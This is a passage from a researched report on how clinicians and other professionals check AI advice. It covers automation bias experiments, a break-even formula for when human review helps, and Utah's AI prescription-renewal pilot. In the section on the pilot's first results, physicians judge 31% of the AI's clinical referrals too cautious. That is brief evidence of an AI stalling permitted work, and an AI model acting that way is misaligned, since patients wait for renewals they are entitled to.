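The trial can't settle this, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. No group received the same flawed text under another name, such as an experienced colleague's. If the errors did more harm under ChatGPT's name than under the colleague's, the machine would be part of the explanation, but if they did equal harm, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would have the better account. A group with no advice would instead show whether flawed advice leaves physicians worse off than working alone.

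In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians read eight chest X-ray cases with advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians choosing antidepressants scored 0.357 for accuracy without advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Correct advice raised the score only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement.

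These results favour the reply, at least for short pieces of advice. Neither experiment used a chatbot, which can argue plausibly and at length for a wrong diagnosis and defend it when questioned. It would also help to record what the physicians looked up, because an accuracy score does not show whether a misled physician had checked the advice.

How employers should respond depends on why professionals accept wrong AI outputs. A warning about AI could help if people overrate machines in particular. But if wrong advice does the same harm whatever its source, professionals need a habit of checking important claims whoever makes them. The patient is harmed just as much either way, and a widely used AI system can give the same wrong answer to far more professionals than one mistaken colleague could.

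Professionals can't count on feeling unsure when an AI output is wrong. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, family doctors diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI output. When that output was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, but the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

### Physicians who kept trusting meaningless labels

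*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting an AI system once they see it fail, in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because both groups had the same chances of recovery.

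In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both the "high" and "low" label groups. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled "high" but only 56% of those labelled "low". As a result, many patients missed a useful treatment because of a meaningless label. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They rated it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

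In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

The physicians had enough evidence to judge the drug more accurately. On those averages, a physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Around 24 of the treated patients and 18 of the untreated ones would have recovered, nearly the same proportion of each group. But the physicians saw one patient at a time, and each recovery after treatment looked like a success for the drug.

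Physicians who followed the labels also gathered less of the evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group did without the drug. The same could happen at a clinic that uses a risk score to decide who gets a treatment, because it would have few untreated high-risk patients for comparison.

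Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians in the first experiment how reliable they thought the AI was. The ratings averaged 3.65 out of 5. Neither these ratings nor the physicians' general attitudes towards AI predicted how strongly the labels influenced treatment, so an employer can't assume that staff who describe themselves as sceptical will be less swayed.

Deferring to the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues concede that the behaviour could reflect a reasonable respect for classification systems, which physicians learn to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. That justifies the treatment decisions better than the ratings at the end. By then the physicians had seen 60 outcomes, and they were asked what the drug had done.

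These experiments had no group whose labels came from a human, so they don't show that AI was the cause. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels it did not explicitly attribute to AI. This fits the view that people defer to official-looking classifications in general.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many AI systems now cite sources so that professionals can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied what physicians do with those citations. The paper describes CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and shows the passages it used. In the main experiment, the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers.

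Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. The researchers hid the source titles so that the name of a respected textbook could not influence the physicians' judgement.

The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, while 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Accuracy improved for 37 of the physicians and fell for one.

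Average accuracy mixes two abilities that a good reviewer needs, so Chanda and colleagues measured them separately:

- Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which she adopted CORA's answer, and it came to 64.3% (110 of 171).
- Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer, and it came to 64.6% (31 of 48).

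A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored it would score the reverse.

Although the percentages are almost equal, physicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors than over-reliance in this experiment, mainly because CORA was usually right when it and the physician disagreed.

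Wrong advice also can't explain all 23 lost answers. In six of them, the physician abandoned a correct answer even though CORA had agreed with her. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Clinicians who assessed 1,300 ear images with AI support corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but the AI had matched their original diagnosis in 33 of those 46. Some people change a right answer simply because they get a second look, so a study that counts every lost answer as automation bias will overstate the problem.

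The table divides the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one passage seen as supportive | No passage seen as supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

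Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a passage supported the wrong one.

Physicians had some reason to consider the citations. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in the citations, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But the counts in the table suggest that physicians gave perceived support too much weight. They saw support in 71% of the disagreements where CORA was right and 48% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Yet about 75% of physicians abandoned their own answer when they saw support, compared with about 25% when they did not.

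A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, so it is not enough to check that the citation exists, or even that it contains the right number. Suppose the software had drafted 128 g of protein for the trainer's client and cited a real guideline on keeping muscle during weight loss. The dietitian might open the guideline and find that it does recommend 1.6 g/kg, but she would still need to notice that the recommendation was for people with healthy kidneys.

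These findings rest on small groups, with only 48 decisions testing resistance to wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. An experiment could separate the effect of support from that of prior doubt by randomly attaching supportive, merely relevant, contradictory or no passages to the same answers.

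Also, no group saw CORA's answers without citations, so nobody knows whether the citations improved accuracy overall. Every physician answered first alone and then with help, so some of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

Other research still gives reason to worry that citations and explanations lead people to accept wrong AI answers. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in AI answers. In another, visual explanations made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which adding explanations to AI recommendations sometimes did more harm than good. An explanation is useful when it contains something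 the professional can test, but it can also simply make an answer sound better.

### Ten seconds for each image

Time pressure is the cause that employers control most directly. Rosbach and colleagues tested its effect on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first without AI, and again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown, the same time the dietitian spent on her draft before signing it.

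The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It was a real detection model, and only about half of its detections on these images were highly accurate, so the experts had genuine mistakes to catch.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. If a pathologist overestimates a sample that is below the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose original estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. Experts corrected such a mistake with the AI's help in only 29 cases. The tool made estimates more accurate on average but slightly increased the errors that might change a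 patient's treatment.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because its denominator includes all the estimates in which the AI was right and this kind of automation bias could not occur. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some estimates close to the 25% threshold would have crossed it on a second attempt even without AI.

The countdown did not make these errors more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but it seemed to make them larger. Their average distance from the true percentage was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test this difference properly, so they could only describe it.

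Better evidence comes from how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its number, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues treat this movement as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has just seen. But a value near 0.5 does not by itself show bias, since splitting the difference is sensible when two independent estimates are equally good. It is more worrying that experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less far.

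A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from a queue of cases and builds up over a day. Someone reviewing her fortieth draft of the afternoon may be less careful than someone reviewing ten images against a clock, but the experiment can't show by how much.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 on the same scale with each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. The pattern was similar in the ear-image study, where professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But when professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

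### Whether regular use erodes the skill to review

If experience helps people resist wrong advice, it matters whether they lose skill by using AI. A dietitian who has stopped calculating protein targets herself may no longer notice that 128 g is too much. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma.

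In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

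The 19 physicians had an average of nearly 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they probably had not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the physicians' concentration might return soon after they stop using the software, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

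The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the physicians may have worked faster. The study has no data on how long physicians spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

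The results with AI add to this doubt. After the software arrived, the detection rate in examinations that used it was 25.3%, no better than the 28.4% the same centres had achieved before without AI. Yet a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that such software raises the rate by about 8 points in randomised trials. If patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the detection rate in that period would be low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI had weakened the physicians' unaided performance and that the same effect in earlier trials had made the software look better than it was. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this hard to support without examining how each of those trials worked.

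Several details make the finding less alarming. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and physicians found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The two centres that had started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Zhou also notes that detection at the centres studied was low, at 25.7% across both periods, compared with a US target of 35%. American physicians might respond differently.

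Later studies have not confirmed the fall. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Detection improved after the software arrived and stayed high even in examinations without it, especially among the best physicians. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial in which physicians became neither better nor worse. This trial is probably *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial that tracked how often physicians found polyps of at least 5 mm.

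In the Japanese data, physicians found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in examinations without the software, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter also suggests that the software may draw physicians' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Physicians would then be making errors of omission while using the software, even if their underlying skill was intact. The study was observational, so the patients examined with the software may have differed from those examined without it, although the letter describes the groups as well matched.

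*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. The data therefore don't support claims that chatbots are already making dietitians or trainers less competent. However, the Polish physicians had learned their work decades before the software arrived. A dietitian who trains with software that sets every protein target might never learn to set them herself, and a study of experienced physicians can't rule that out.

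## Whether human review improves on the AI alone

The usual safeguard against wrong AI outputs is to have a professional check each one. This works only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. She may not, especially if the system is accurate, because most of the outputs she could change are already correct. If the AI alone is more accurate than a professional using it, requiring her review makes clients' advice worse on average.

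### The break-even error rate

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of its outputs. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and spoils a share o of the correct ones. After her review, the share of wrong outputs is:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first term covers the AI errors she misses, and the second covers the errors she introduces. Review helps only if the total is lower than e, so the errors she removes (ec) must outnumber those she adds ((1 − e)o). Solving for e gives the break-even point:

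review helps only if e > o / (c + o)

For example, a reviewer who corrects 65% of wrong outputs and introduces errors into 5% of correct ones would break even when about 7% of the AI's outputs are wrong (0.05 / 0.70). The table shows the results when she reviews 1,000 drafts from AI systems of differing accuracy.

| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Error rate after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
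| 20% | 130 | 40 | 11% |
| 10% | 65 | 45 | 8% |
| 4% | 26 | 48 | 6.2% |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of the weakest system and adds more than half again to those of the best one.

A clinic can apply this test without knowing e, c or o. Overrides must fix more errors than they introduce. The clinic can estimate whether they do by having someone other than the original reviewer judge a sample of past overrides.

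The published counts from the dermatology experiment with CORA imply that CORA alone was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, while physicians who had seen its answers were wrong in 17.4%. The physicians were right in 34% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 10% of those where it was right. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if CORA were wrong in more than about 24% of decisions.

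### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, which can make review look worse than it is. At a 4% error rate, the reviewer in the example corrects 26 errors and adds 48. If the corrected errors are protein targets that would damage a client's kidneys, and the added ones are slightly worse breakfasts, the client is still better off. Her review does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about 1.85 times as harmful as those she adds (48 / 26). But one change to a correct potassium limit could outweigh many small improvements.

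The value of e also depends on what the AI was told. Suppose an AI system gets 4% of drafts wrong when it has all the facts, and in a real clinic another 6% are wrong because a fact is missing, for a total of 10%. A dietitian who has interviewed the clients might catch 80% of the errors that come from missing facts and 65% of the others. If she also spoils 5% of the correct drafts, the error rate falls to 7.1%. An equally skilled and careful colleague who sees only what the AI saw catches none of the errors from missing facts, and her review raises the rate to 11.9%.

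The values of c and o can also change. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one, and the errors that remain in a good system's output may be the hardest to notice. If c fell from 65% to 30%, the break-even point would double to about 14%. If she changed an output only when she could name a specific reason, o might fall to 1%, which would put the break-even point at 1.5% if c stayed at 65%. A clinic whose reviewers spoil good drafts could therefore try to reduce o before it gives up on review.

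Review may also help some clients and harm others. In the Turkish diet study, the six strongest models had a flag rate of about 34% for patients with kidney disease and about 6% for everyone else. If every flag were a real error, the reviewer in the example would cut the error rate to 15% for the kidney patients but raise it to nearly 7% for everyone else. She would do more good by spending all her time on the kidney patients.

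### Physicians, AI, and both together

Researchers have more often studied whether AI improves physicians' answers than whether physician review improves the AI's. A trial can show a large benefit from giving physicians AI without showing whether the AI would have done better alone.

A 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which tested diagnosis from written cases, strengthened the objection to review. Physicians with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. A second trial by Goh and colleagues, in 2025, tested decisions about patient care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

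Also in 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a more accurate AI leaves less to correct.

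One explanation for the 2024 trial's result was that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving physicians a customised GPT-4, the system that tended to echo physicians' own diagnoses. It analysed the case, listed where its reasoning and the physician's agreed and differed, and invited discussion. The researchers customised the model only by changing its instructions.

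Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part in the study between December 2024 and January 2025. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 27 of them to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

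Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where they came from. The scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The 43 physicians' first answers served as the baseline without AI. To measure the AI alone, the researchers graded 30 of its initial answers from the group that consulted it first, five for each case.

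| Condition | Answers graded | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional resources only | 146 | 75% |
| AI consulted second | 146 | 82% |
| AI consulted first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The 90% reported in the abstract for the AI alone seems to be the median of 89.5%, rounded. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, by 9.9 percentage points when they consulted it first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 when they consulted it second (4.0 to 9.6). The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

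The order did matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient directly. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on these parts than those who saw it second. Among those who saw it second, these scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI helped most in cases where physicians would otherwise have scored very badly.

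As with CORA, some of the second group's gain may come from looking at the case a second time. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, because both trials used the same cases and scoring. But 32% of the physicians in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the later trial.

The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first are the best group to compare with the AI alone, because their position is closest to that of someone checking a draft. They scored 85% and the AI alone scored 87%, a difference that was not significant. With only 30 AI answers, the comparison could miss a modest benefit or a modest harm from the physicians' involvement. The AI's score is also uncertain because its instructions had it suggest seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three.

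The physicians did catch some errors. One noticed that the AI had reported a fever when the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The trial doesn't show how often they caught errors, because a score with partial credit doesn't show which answers they corrected and which they spoiled. A trial to measure c and o would record whether each part of the AI's answer was right before and after the physician reviewed it.

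Two meta-analyses published in 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, found that physicians using language models did better on average than physicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. Bokov and colleagues add that the size of the benefit varied between models, study designs and types of case, and that the risk of publication bias was substantial. These averages support giving physicians AI, but they can't justify requiring physicians to review the AI's output, because they compare physicians using AI with physicians alone, not with AI alone.

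GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on written cases like these, which makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on them there.

### How far written cases represent practice

As in the diet studies, the AI in these trials received a complete case. Everett and colleagues point out that they took for granted the skills needed to produce one, such as taking a history, examining the patient and choosing tests. They also note that models learn from text containing many such cases, which may give AI an advantage it wouldn't have with a real patient.

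Bokov and colleagues describe a test by Hager and colleagues that used 2,400 real cases and included gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and following treatment guidelines. They concluded that strong diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee adequate performance across the whole process.

The reviewer also has less information in a written case than she would at work. She can't ask the patient another question or notice that he is out of breath, so an experiment may understate c as well as e. On the other hand, she has ten minutes for each case, nobody interrupts her, and she knows the researchers will grade her answer. It isn't obvious in which direction the overall result would change in a clinic, and finding out would require data from places where AI outputs take effect without review.

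### Utah's prescription renewals

Few regulators let an AI system advise or treat people without someone checking each output, although the insulin pump described earlier already adjusts doses without such checks. The most closely watched example is in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI that renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow this. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

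The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for an AI to renew prescriptions. Despite the title, the parties had signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

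A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects he has had, what else he takes and whether his health has changed.
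4. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. It refers complicated or worrying cases to a physician licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician. The patient can ask for one at any point.

The agreement reduces human review in stages. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. (Fortune (2026) reported the first stage as 250 renewals for each category of drug, which would mean much more review than the agreement requires.)

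Under the agreement, the state's licensing division also will not discipline a clinician for relying on the AI if she is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the later stages, this in effect lets clinicians rely on the AI alone with the licensing authority's consent. Patients keep their right to sue.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first stage in August, with physicians reviewing every renewal. The results published so far therefore describe AI with physician review, although news reports in January had described renewals without human oversight.

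In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Of the referrals the AI made for clinical reasons, physicians considered 31% too cautious.

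These figures allow a rough test of whether the first physician's review helped. She questioned nine of every 100 recommended renewals, and the second physician sided with the AI on about six of those nine. If the second physician was right each time, only about a third of the first physician's objections were justified, less than the half required by the formula.

But a request for more information only delays the patient's renewal, whereas a wrong renewal could injure him. Two unnecessary requests for each justified one may be worthwhile, and under the severity test they would be if a wrong renewal did more than twice the harm of a short delay.

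The second physician isn't a reliable judge of the first, either. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. The 97% figure also favors the AI, because the second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, which gave the AI a second chance at agreement. A fairer check would also have the second physician review some of the renewals the first had approved. Both physicians relied on information the AI had collected, so neither could easily tell if it had missed a fact. The state has since started an independent review.

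The rate at which reviewers agree with an AI is also a poor measure of its accuracy. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and reviewers catch only 20% of its errors and never object to a correct output, they will agree with 95% of its outputs. They will also agree with 95% if the AI is always right and they mistakenly object to 5% of its outputs.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

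The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the pilot as it ran, but a physician had authorised every renewal. The sample is also small for detecting rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as 1.2% (dividing three by the number of patients gives a rough 95% upper limit).

Before the launch, Doctronic promoted a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The study is weak evidence about renewals, because assessing a new complaint raises different questions from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

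### What the AI is not told

Suppose the trainer's client asks Doctronic to renew his ACE inhibitor five months after his first visit. Lisinopril, a common ACE inhibitor, is on the list. The dispensing record shows that he has collected his tablets on time, but not that his eGFR has fallen from 38 to 28 or whether his potassium has risen. The AI is supposed to ask whether he has had the appropriate blood tests, but he could truthfully say yes without knowing the results.

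A dispensing record usually lacks laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that ordinary renewals are often based on little more information. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth services renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Utah pharmacists can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

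This is a good reason not to compare the AI with an ideal physician. How it compares with a hurried one is still uncertain, because the memorandum concedes that precise national data on how carefully physicians review renewals are limited. It also concedes that past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

The memorandum relies partly on the drug list, which it describes as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list seems inconsistent with that description. It includes lisinopril and spironolactone, and physicians normally check kidney function and potassium in patients who take either drug. It also includes chlorthalidone, and the memorandum itself proposes a blood test for patients on that drug.

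The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or accept a free telehealth appointment, instead of requiring access to the record. Patients who decline both would give a reason. Requiring access would exclude people with no regular physician, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has dropped two drugs from the list.

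Access matters because some patients would otherwise go without their drugs. The break-even formula assumes that everyone receives the output, reviewed or not. If a patient has to wait three weeks for review and stops taking his blood pressure tablets, the comparison should include that harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Only some of those deaths result from difficulty getting a renewal, though, and the pilot has not yet been shown to prevent any.

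### The case against removing the physician

The AMA opposes letting AI prescribe independently. When the pilot became public, AMA chief executive John Whyte said that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a concern that the AI might miss subtle signs or drug interactions that a physician would catch. Oskowitz replied that the system runs more checks than a typical visit includes and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published result from the pilot supports that claim.

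*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) quotes AMA policy that a qualified human should generally be in the loop for medical decisions, "with few exceptions". The policy defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Tyroch's own resolution, which she put to the AMA's section for private practice, goes further and calls for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

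The American College of Physicians argues in a letter that a request for a prescription renewal can be a chance to discover that an illness is getting worse or that a drug is causing problems. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted by Straight Arrow News, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, leaving the clinician to work out whether the drug caused it.

The physician has access to facts that the AI lacks, which raises c in the formula. But this supports review only if she speaks to the patient. A physician who approves the AI's recommendation from the same screen can't learn those facts, whether she works for Doctronic or an ordinary clinic. If the worry is about what patients reveal in conversation, a periodic appointment would address it better than having a physician sign every renewal.

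The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The state refused but later set up a joint working group with the board.

### Further pilots in Utah

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah approved in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and chooses an acne treatment, which can be a new prescription rather than a renewal. Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to assign diagnoses and draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Licensed physical therapists review the plans at first.

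Nolla's pilot starts with low-risk drugs. HealthDay reports that it covers only eight creams and other topical medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, then check at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees these reviews.

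Before each reduction in review, Nolla must show at least 95% agreement between its AI and the reviewing physicians. The AI must also not have missed any case that its rules required it to stop or refer to a physician. The second condition is more useful because it covers the errors most likely to harm someone and doesn't let a large number of easy cases offset them. But meeting it proves little if few patients need to be stopped or referred. If only five of the first 100 patients had a reason to be refused, an AI that missed a fifth of such cases would still have about a one in three chance of catching all five.

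## How review is built into advisory work

When a professional has to check each AI output, the order in which she works affects what she catches. A dietitian who reads a finished meal plan before she opens the chart may judge the plan only by what it contains, and miss a disease that nobody entered. A sensible order for one client is:

1. Complete the facts about the client.
2. Form a provisional view and write it down.
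3. Read the output.
4. Check the items most likely to be wrong or harmful.
5. Open the sources behind any claim that affects the plan.
6. Decide.
7. Record the reasons.
8. Follow up.

None of the studies below tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

### Complete the facts

This step catches facts that nobody gave the software. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a check for missing facts into its record software. If a clinician records no vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, an AI tool shows a red alert that she must acknowledge before going on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). In their study of the tool, errors in history-taking fell more than any other kind.

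*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators list the facts diet software must have when it is used in higher-risk settings. If a fact is missing, the software should ask for it, give only general education, withhold the plan or refer the client to a professional.

The trainer should therefore ask his client about diagnoses and drugs before typing anything into a chatbot. Once he learns of the diabetes and kidney disease, he must stop work on the diet and refer the client to a dietitian, passing on the client's medical details. He also needs clearance from the client's doctor before designing an exercise programme, and should ask the doctor how hard the client can safely work while taking a beta-blocker. If the client reports chest pain or unusual breathlessness, he should see the doctor before doing any training.

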